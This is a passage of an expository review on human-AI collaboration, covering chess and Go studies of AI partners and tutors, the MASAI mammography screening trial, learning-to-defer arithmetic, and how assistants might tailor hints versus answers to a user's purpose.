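The expector's rule for tag-team follows directly from the coin. After it moves, the opposing team moves, and then its own team moves again. Let s record who makes these two moves, with 1 for a strong player and 0 for a weak one, so that s is 11, 10, 01 or 00. Let w(m, s) be the team's chance of winning if the expector plays move m and s comes up. Each s has a probability of one quarter, so the expector chooses the m with the largest value of

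¼ × [w(m, 11) + w(m, 10) + w(m, 01) + w(m, 00)].

In hand-and-brain, the expector knows who moves next but not which move the hand will choose. For each type of piece p, it takes the moves m that the hand might make with such a piece and weights each one's winning chance by the probability that the hand will choose it. It names the p with the largest value of

Σ P(m | p) × w(m).

Adding a third move, C, to moves A and B from the earlier example shows how the tag-team rule works. C sets a trap that a weak opponent falls into and a strong one avoids.

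| Next two players (opponent, then own team) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, strong | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Strong, weak | 54% | 73% | 66% |
| Weak, strong | 90% | 75% | 92% |
| Weak, weak | 54% | 73% | 90% |
| Average | 72% | 74% | 79% |

An ordinary engine considers only the first row and plays A. An agent that expected mistakes from its partner but not from the opponent would average the first two rows and play B. The expector averages all four rows and plays C.

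All three agents outscored Leela in both games. The table gives each agent's share of the points, counting a draw as half a point.

| Strong partner | Tag-team | Hand-and-brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The last column for the expector and attuned agents refers to their tag-team versions. Elsewhere in the paper, the two agents' hand-and-brain scores are 55% and 56%, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

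The agents lost most of their ordinary games against Leela, so they did not win the tag-team games by being better at chess. By the Elo formula, the expector performed about 315 points below Leela in ordinary chess but about 120 points above it in tag-team games. If the agents had won just because a weaker partner is easier to play with, Maia would have been the ideal partner for itself, but it did far worse than Leela in that role.

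### Where the extra points came from

Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In tag-team, the expector's own moves lowered it by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's weak partner lowered it by only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Compared with Leela, the expector lost about 0.2 points more on each of its own moves and saved about 0.8 on each of its partner's.

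This gap between two copies of the same weak player arose because the expector left its partner in easier positions and the opposing weak player in harder ones. The opposing weak player lost 1.38 points more when it moved straight after the expector than when it moved after the expector's partner.

To compare the two effects, Hamade and colleagues made one version of the expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The trap-setting version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57%, compared with 66.5% for the full version. Misleading the opponent was therefore more effective than helping the partner. The researchers suggest that it is also easier, because a trap only has to work on the next move, while help has to remain useful after the opponent replies.

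A doctor and a diagnostic AI have no weak opponent to mislead, so the 57% figure is a better guide to what this method could add outside games. The method still beats Leela, which is good evidence that an AI can help a weaker partner by choosing moves other than the best ones.

The results in hand-and-brain are less encouraging. Only the expector made its hand play better than it would have alone, saving 0.3 points per move. The tree agent had the highest score, yet its hand played slightly worse moves than it would have chosen without guidance. The agent's advantage seems to have come largely from its opponents' mistakes. When it steered its hand to a different piece and got the move it wanted, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

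A brain can't succeed just by agreeing with its hand. When Hamade and colleagues let Maia choose moves without a brain, it scored only 40% against a team of Leela as the brain and its hand, so Leela's corrections helped the hand more than they confused it.

### How well the AI must know its partner

These agents had an advantage that no assistant has with a person. The expector predicted its partner's moves using Maia, the same model that was playing as its partner, so it had the exact probability of each move, though it could not determine which one its partner would pick.

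The advantage shrank or disappeared when the partner changed. With a partner rated 1900, the tag-team tree agent built for a partner rated 1100 scored only 41.5%, and the attuned agent for hand-and-brain scored 37.5%. The reverse mismatch did less harm, since agents built for the stronger partner all scored at least 51% with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents built for weak players take risks to exploit mistakes that better players don't make. A designer who is unsure of people's skill may therefore do better to overestimate it.

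A strong AI also needs to be designed for the kinds of mistakes its partner makes, not only for the partner's strength. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100-rated Maia, then used it as the weak player. The expector built for Maia scored 44%. It had learned to predict human-like mistakes, and weakened engines make different ones.

People with the same rating also differ from each other. Hamade and colleagues tested the expector with 23 programs that each imitated a particular Lichess player, but gave it only the general Maia for the nearest rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23. For two other players, they also tried an expector tailored to the individual, which raised the score from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other.

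Knowing the individual therefore seems to help a lot, but according to *Matilda* (2026), the earlier method needed at least 5,000 games per player and was of little use with 1,000. Maia4All, a newer method introduced in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from players who resemble the new one and needs only about 20 games. Nobody seems to have combined it with Hamade and colleagues' agents yet.

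The main limit of these experiments is that every weak partner was a program. Maia learned from positions that people reach, and a game with Leela as a partner may lead to quite different positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked whether Maia still plays like a person in such a team. It found most of the human habits it looked for, but Maia did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although people tend to overlook them. A human partner may also get tired, lose confidence or change how they play because of what the AI does.

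### Tests with people

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) later tested the central idea on people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained a program on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict the result of a game if people of a given rating played on from a given position. Their assistant, Valuemax, recommends the move after which such people do best, while Stockfish recommends the move that is best if everyone plays well.

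The researchers first simulated games in which an assistant chose a single move and a human-like program played the rest. Valuemax's moves led to slightly better results than Stockfish's at every level, by just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400. In most positions, the choice between the two assistants makes little difference.

Confirming such small differences with people would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected 100 positions where their simulation predicted that Valuemax's move would be at least 20 points better than Stockfish's. Twenty players from local chess clubs each played 30 games from these positions. The first move was Valuemax's choice in a third of the games, Stockfish's in another third, and the move a person had originally played in the rest. The participant then took over against a program that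 imitated players of a similar level.

Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after Valuemax's moves than after Stockfish's. At the lowest level, the difference was more than 35 points. Above 2000 there was no difference, although the simulation had predicted one. Strong players could evidently follow up Stockfish's moves better than the researchers' program predicted.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the best move can be the wrong advice for a person. But the size of the effect applies only to positions chosen because they favoured Valuemax, and the players had to accept its moves. Some of the gain may also have come from trapping the opponent, which made human-like mistakes too, and the experiment does not separate this from the gain from helping the player.

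The simulations also suggest that the right advice depends on how often the assistant steps in. For players rated 800, Valuemax outperformed Stockfish until the assistant was choosing about half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did so only until the assistant was choosing about 5% of the moves. An assistant that steps in often can play the difficult follow-up itself, so it has less reason to avoid positions that its partner can't handle.

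People also have to accept an AI as a partner, and imitating human play doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players played hand-and-brain chess with a 1500-rated version of Maia, choosing before each move whether to be the hand or the brain. They won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4, yet rated their trust in Maia at only 3 out of 6 and their satisfaction at 2.7.

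The players knew their partner, Maia, was an AI but not how strong it was, and several had expected it to be better. One began restricting Maia's choices after it lost a knight, and another became convinced it was playing badly on purpose. Many chose to be the brain when they feared a blunder, because naming the piece limited the damage Maia could do. They chose to be the hand when they had too many options and wanted Maia to narrow them down.

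Hamade and colleagues' agents might face a similar problem. A person who sees a strong AI choose a worse move may conclude that the AI is weak, unless someone explains that it chose the move to suit them. This is a guess, because Nargund and colleagues did not test those agents.

An assistant can also base its advice on what its partner is trying to do. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) adapted CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy, to suggest moves and messages that fit the player's own intentions. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move their armies. The advice let novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Reading the suggestions could help even players who did not follow them. But the study covered only a dozen games, too few to measure how much the advice helped.

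### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

In all of these experiments, the person and the AI work on the same game. In many jobs they could divide the cases instead, with the AI deciding some and people deciding the rest. Learning to defer is a method in which software learns from past cases which new ones to pass to a person.

The basic rule is simple. For a case x, let a(x) be the chance that the AI is right and h(x) the chance that the person is right. If the person's time is worth c in accuracy, the software should pass on the case when

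h(x) − a(x) > c.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are routine, 100 are unusual, and c is zero. The AI is right in 98% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones, while the person is right in 92% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones.

| Who decides | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 908 |
| AI decides everything | 942 |
| AI decides routine cases, person decides unusual ones | 962 |
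| AI decides 900 random cases, person decides the other 100 | about 939 |

The person is worse than the AI overall but still increases the number of correct cases by 20. They never see the AI's answers to the routine cases, so they can't overrule correct ones. In trials where clinicians have the final say, many lower the AI's accuracy by overruling its correct answers.

The last row shows that the gain depends entirely on choosing the right cases. An AI's confidence gives, at best, some information about a(x), but a case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for a person. The software therefore also needs records of how people did on similar cases. Choosing cases by the AI's confidence alone achieved very little in the earlier experiment with GPT-5-mini.

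If a law requires a person to decide every case, the AI can't decide the routine ones by itself. It can still help people decide how much attention to give each case, an approach the MASAI trial tested in Swedish breast cancer screening.

Radiologists in screening programmes may read hundreds of mammograms a week, most with no sign of cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In many programmes, two radiologists read each one. In MASAI, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*, The ASCO Post). Assigning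 radiologists by score is a fixed rule, not learning to defer in the strict sense, because the AI never decided a case alone and had not learned which scans people read better.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and later excluded 19 of them, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) brings together the figures from this analysis and the two earlier ones. Interval cancers are cancers found between one screening and the next, so they include cancers that screening missed.

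| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Ending double reading entirely would have cut readings by about half, so only a small minority of women had a second reading.

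This is strong evidence that dividing attention can save a great deal of work without making screening worse. It is less clear whether it saves lives. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, by only about 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

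MASAI also can't show which part of the AI's help mattered. Removing the second reader is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from the areas the AI highlighted or from radiologists looking more closely at scans with high scores. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

This division of work depends on how accurate the AI's score is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in past screenings, version 1.7 of one screening AI (the same version number of Transpara that MASAI used) gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. A newer version gave that score to 93.5%. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of the women who later had interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those women would have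 had a single reader. A second reader might have missed many of these cancers too, since two radiologists can both overlook what is barely visible.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This protects the radiologists' first readings from automation bias and gives every woman two human readers, but it does not achieve the 44% reduction in readings seen in MASAI.

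## How people learn from an AI that is better than they are

A strong AI helps its partner during a game when it chooses moves the partner can follow. We can tell whether the partner has learned anything only when they later face new problems without the AI. The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial kept little of the benefit.

People can learn from a stronger AI in three ways. They can copy its moves when the same position comes up. They can choose their own moves and then study how the AI rates them, which shows where they went wrong but not why. Or someone can teach them an idea behind the AI's play, which they can apply to positions they have never studied. Professional Go players often copy AI moves and study AI ratings, so the best evidence on both comes from Go. The evidence on teaching ideas comes from one chess experiment.

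### How professional Go changed

Professional Go players study with engines but play their tournament games without them, so those games test what they have learned. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. In each position, KataGo picked its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had made. The quality of the player's move is

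100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the quality is 97.

The average quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues had expected more progress in the earlier decades.

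The researchers also measured how early each game's sequence of moves stopped matching any earlier recorded game. If earlier games contain the same first nine moves but none contains the same first ten, move 10 is the novel one. Novel moves tend to come later as the record grows, because there are more old games to match. But after 2016, players suddenly began departing from known sequences earlier.

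*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined a shorter period in more detail. The study used another engine, Leela Zero, to rate 750,990 moves from 25,033 professional games played between 2015 and 2019, and compared play before and after February 2017, when players could first get a program at least as good as the best person. Before that date, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move in the first 30 moves, compared with the engine's choice. After it, they lost about 0.76 points less, an improvement of roughly 30%. They also made fewer large errors, and the win probability lost on the worst mistake in a typical game fell by 4 to 7 points.

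Players under 28 gained 0.21 to 0.27 points per move more than older players. When Choi and colleagues split the players into three age groups, teenagers gained most and players aged 30 or over gained least. They suggest this is because young professionals are more open to new technology and less attached to what they already know. Young players may also have spent more hours with the engines, but the game records don't show how long anyone used them.

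The improvement was largest in the opening. The extra gain for younger players was 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves but 0.053 over the first 180. That implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move from move 31 to move 180.

The timing makes AI the most likely cause, but something else could have changed in 2017, so Choi and colleagues compared countries. Players from China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players from Japan, where interest in AI Go seemed to be lower. Part of the evidence on interest comes from Google searches, which are a poor measure of interest in China because Google is blocked there. But AlphaGo's two famous matches took place in South Korea and China, and players from all three countries had followed similar trends before 2017. Japanese professionals could use the same engines, so the comparison probably understates the effect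 of AI.

### Whether players learned or memorised

A professional who memorised the engine's favourite openings would score better on both studies' measures without understanding Go any better. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
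- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These replies had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dated just before 2016. Human players still left the record earlier than before, so they were not merely repeating those games.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorising parts of the board. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, and such a sequence can be useful even if the rest of the board is new. Shin Jin-seo was still playing the flying knife from memory against KataGo after the whole-board position had become new. A player may also have memorised the engine's second choice or its answer to a common mistake, and either would pass as independent thinking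 in these tests.

Choi and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger gains in the opening, but their data can't distinguish between them. One is that players see the same opening moves repeatedly, which fits memorisation well. A professional who plays 100 practice games with an engine will see similar early moves in all of them, but will meet a particular middlegame position only once. The other is that the opening offers the most choices and is the hardest stage to evaluate, so players had relied most on convention there and had most to correct.

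It is also unclear how much novelty contributed. Before superhuman AI, a game's novel move, the one that first departed from previously recorded games, was about 0.61 points worse than comparable moves. Afterwards, it was only 0.09 points worse. Novel moves improved by about 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves, but they account for only about 3% of the total improvement because each game has just one among the 60 moves counted.

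Departing early from previously recorded games may have led players to make better moves later, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of positions players choose. It treats the board as a network of stone groups and contested areas. Two of these are strongly linked if an extra stone somewhere on the board tends to change the prospects of both. A single number, called tension, is high when many parts of the board depend on each other, so that a player can't settle one fight without affecting others. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level.

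The title overstates the finding, because tension began rising after 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with programs such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues put that program's rating below 2,000 when the best people were at about 3,800, so professionals had little to learn from it. Something else probably started the trend and may also have contributed to it after 2016. High tension alone doesn't indicate skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. People's error rates also climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions, but they still handle them less well than engines do.

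### Why an estimate in points helps students

In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said that professionals used to replay a game together and argue about which move had lost it. Now the engine shows the win probability after every move, he said, and those discussions have become almost meaningless.

Win probability has a weakness as a teaching tool, because the same mistake lowers it by different amounts depending on who is ahead. Suppose that, late in a game, a player who leads by L points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L/2)). The table shows the effect of a three-point mistake.

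| Lead before the mistake | Lead after it | Win probability before | Win probability after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 points | 62.2% | 26.9% | 35.4 points |
| 6 points | 3 points | 95.3% | 81.8% | 13.5 points |
| 12 points | 9 points | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.9 points |

A student reviewing the last game would see almost no change and might repeat the move in a closer game, where it would lose. An estimate in points shows the same three-point loss each time.

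KataGo gives such an estimate, which earlier AI programs did not. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that this made it immediately more useful for study, because people also judge a game by counting points. Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences better than KataGo in their match but could not tell whether one line would leave him nine points ahead and another eight. If Morse is right, KataGo's estimate gives players the judgement they lack. This is one teacher's opinion, and a trial could test it by giving some students point estimates and others only win probabilities.

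The same weakness affects the studies of professional play, since both measure quality by win probability. Many games are nearly decided by move 150, so even a poor move after that barely changes the win probability. Players could have improved a lot at that stage with little effect on the measure, which may partly explain why the gains seem concentrated in the opening.

Players can't tell from either kind of number why a move was a mistake. A player who learns that a move lost four points still has to work out what the better move achieves, and may draw the wrong lesson.

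### Teaching grandmasters an idea from AlphaZero

Researchers have tried to find the ideas that AlphaZero uses to play chess. Its neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one for each layer. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers can predict many human chess concepts from these numbers, although the program never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not already have.

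They represent a concept as a list of weights, v. Multiplying each weight by the matching number in a layer, z, and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find v without knowing what the concept is, they used AlphaZero's search, which compares possible continuations. Let z⁺ stand for the numbers along the continuation it prefers and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. They looked for weights that make

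v · z⁺ higher than v · z⁻

at every step of the two continuations, and kept as many weights as possible at zero so that v would pick out one thing. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Those versions differ in what AlphaZero learned late, which is more likely to be advanced. The researchers also chose layers in which AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than grandmasters' games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer).

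The next test was whether each candidate concept could be taught to a machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if training on its positions helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

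The researchers then checked whether each concept was new. They tried to rebuild its v from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

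To turn a surviving concept into puzzles, they picked positions in which the same v separated AlphaZero's preferred plan from a worse one. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

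Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
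| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

These results are encouraging, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.3. The gain could still be real, but it is much less certain.

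The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned to look for strange moves because those kept turning out to be right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison for the machine student but not for the people. They also did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or used them in their own games.

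The researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The grandmasters had to learn the concept from examples, which may be possible only for people who already know almost everything else about the game.

### When help prevents learning

World champions have strong reasons to study a solution until they understand it, but most learners can use an AI to get the work done instead. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested how access to AI affected learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. After a lesson, pupils practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a tutoring version. They then took an exam without any help.

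| Help during practice | Practice score compared with notes alone | Exam score compared with notes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with the ordinary version often just asked for the answer. They did not notice that they had learned less, and a teacher would not have found out by asking them or by looking at their practice scores. GPT-4 got only about half of these problems right. Current models would give pupils better answers to copy, so practice scores would be an even worse guide to what they had learned.

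Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, this group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill someone needs to check an AI's work.

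People who handed over the coding or had the AI fix their errors averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or made sure they understood the code it had written, averaged 65% or more. People chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have been more curious or more skilled from the start.

Other trials have found that AI can teach well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half started with the tutor and half with the class. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. Students took the test straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how much they remembered weeks later. They also worked at their own pace with the tutor but not in class, which may account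 for part of the difference.

### What separates good help from bad

The tutoring programs in the Turkish and Harvard trials gave hints or single steps instead of complete answers. This is the most plausible reason they did better than an ordinary chatbot, but teachers had also supplied them with correct solutions and, in Turkey, notes on common mistakes. The trials therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers and how much from accurate help. In Turkey, the tutoring program prevented the harm but didn't raise exam scores above those of pupils who had only their notes.

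Trying a problem before seeing the answer probably also helps people learn. The engineers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is good practice for finding faults. Similarly, Go professionals make every decision in a tournament game alone and consult the engine afterwards, so its ratings apply to their own reasoning. This may be why professionals improved with engines that give the answer to any position on request, while pupils with GPT-4 did worse. The comparison is loose, because professionals are also far more motivated than most pupils and will soon play another game without help.

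The problems must also be hard enough to teach something but easy enough to solve with some help. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to be just within the players' reach. An ordinary chess engine is little help in choosing problems for weaker players, because it finds the best move but doesn't show which players would find it.

Human-like engines such as Maia could fill this gap. Suppose one gives these chances that a player will find the best move:

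| Position | Rated 1300 | Rated 1500 | Rated 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture an undefended piece | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Attack two pieces at once | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Make a quiet defensive rook move | 3% | 4% | 6% |

A player rated 1500 would gain little from the first position and probably could not yet understand the third. The second is a good exercise because players at that level miss the move fairly often and slightly stronger players miss it much less. A human-like engine could also be a practice opponent that makes the mistakes a student will meet in real games.

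Even Maia-2's predictions are too inconsistent to use one position at a time, but a tutor could average them over many positions of the same kind. To test this, researchers would have to give some players exercises chosen by the engine and others ordinary exercises of similar difficulty, then compare how much each group improves in games played without help.

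## How an assistant should fit its help to a person's reason for taking part

A program that gives hints instead of answers suits a pupil preparing for an exam, but it would be a nuisance to a doctor with a patient waiting. The same AI can serve both if it changes what it shows and when.

### One X-ray and three readers

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small nodule, a round spot that could be an early cancer, partly behind the collarbone. A hospital's AI detects it and estimates a 30% chance that it is cancer. Three people open the image: a radiologist with 40 more X-rays to read before her shift ends, a trainee, and a reviewer whose independent judgement the law requires.

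| Reader | Before the reader answers | After the reader answers | What the AI holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The marked spot, the chance of cancer and the patient's last X-ray | A warning if her report leaves out the spot | Long explanations and marks that rarely matter |
| Trainee | The image and the patient's history, then hints | The AI's answer, its reasons and the confirmed diagnosis | The answer, until the trainee has tried |
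| Reviewer | The image, the history and earlier X-rays | The AI's answer | Every trace of the AI's opinion, until the reviewer has recorded a judgement |

The radiologist wants a correct report quickly. Making her answer before she sees the AI's answer would slow her down, and it did not improve accuracy in the trial by Everett and colleagues. She also needs to know what the AI did not check. If it checks for nodules but not broken ribs, displaying "no other findings" could lead her to skip the ribs.

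The trainee wants to be able to find such a nodule next year without help. A useful first hint would be to compare the areas behind the two collarbones. Prompt and accurate feedback helps people learn, as Berger and colleagues note, but the trainee can't get it from a new X-ray because nobody yet knows whether the nodule is cancer. The hospital could instead use old X-rays for which a biopsy has settled the diagnosis, including some that the AI got wrong. If the trainee is reading for a real patient, the AI should hold back its answer only if a supervising radiologist sees that answer at once, because the trainee's mistake could otherwise harm the patient.

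The reviewer is useful because people and AI make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. It was 0.41 between a person and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. People's errors overlapped more with a model's when they had its help, so a reviewer who sees the AI's mark first provides less of the independence that the law requires.

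Hiding the mark may not be enough. If the software sorts X-rays by the AI's score, the reviewer can guess the AI's opinion from an image's place in the list. The software should also keep the reviewer's first judgement on record if they change it later.

Some laws on human review don't require a blind first reading, in which the reviewer judges a case before seeing the system's output. Most of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about people being able to interpret and override that output, which they can only do after seeing it. A blind first reading takes extra time, but it is worthwhile when the law requires a separate check.

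### A puzzle whose answer would spoil it

A hobbyist is stuck on a chess puzzle. White can win by sacrificing the queen to draw away the rook that guards Black's back rank. The hobbyist has chosen what Suits calls an unnecessary obstacle, and an assistant that reveals the move removes it.

The assistant could ask which black piece guards the back rank, and later what might force it to leave. If the hobbyist tries a wrong move, the assistant could play Black's best reply and let them see why the move fails. It should hide the engine's score, because otherwise a player could find the solution by trying every move and watching the score.

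The trainee would get similar hints, but if the hints fail, the trainee has to see the answer eventually, since a radiologist who never learns to spot such nodules will miss them in patients. The hobbyist can leave the puzzle unsolved overnight and may enjoy it more the next day.

### How a system can learn the reason

The simplest way for an assistant to learn why someone is taking part is to ask. This works badly if it asks so often that people click any answer to dismiss the question. People may also give the answer that sounds best. For example, a student may say they want to understand the material when they mainly want to finish it.

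If the user can select a mode, such as a button for studying, the assistant doesn't have to keep asking what kind of help they want. This typically fails when people forget that the mode is on after their goal changes, or never discover that it exists. A mode is also coarse, since someone may want to learn the statistics in a report but not how to format the tables.

An assistant can use context to infer a user's purpose without asking for any effort from them. A hospital's software can identify who has logged in and whether the image comes from a teaching archive or the emergency department. But job titles are an unreliable guide to purpose, since a trainee who covers the night shift alone needs the same help as a radiologist.

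Inference from behaviour can pick up reasons that nobody has stated, and it can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose 20% of people who send an assistant a chess position want to solve it themselves, and the rest want the move. One of them adds, "I've been staring at this for ten minutes." If 60% of the would-be solvers would write that, but only 10% of the others, the chance that this person wants to solve it is

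(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

The right response also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If spoiling a puzzle is three times as bad as giving an unwanted hint, a hint is better whenever the chance that the person wants to solve it themselves is above 25%, or 1/(1 + 3). The assistant should therefore give the move to someone who sends only the position, and a hint to the person who added the remark. It could also give the hint and offer the move in the same message, which takes little more effort than asking. For the busy radiologist, withholding the answer is the worse mistake, since a delay may matter and seeing the answer early spoils nothing for her.

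Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make this kind of inference central to the AI "thought partners" they propose in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They argue that a good partner understands the person, that the person can understand it, and that the two share enough understanding of the world to work on the same problem. They suggest building such systems on models of how people infer each other's goals and beliefs from their actions. The paper sets out a research programme, so it doesn't show that such a partner would help the trainee more than a simple button would.

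### Choosing the kind of help by trial

A system can also learn from experience which help suits which person. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

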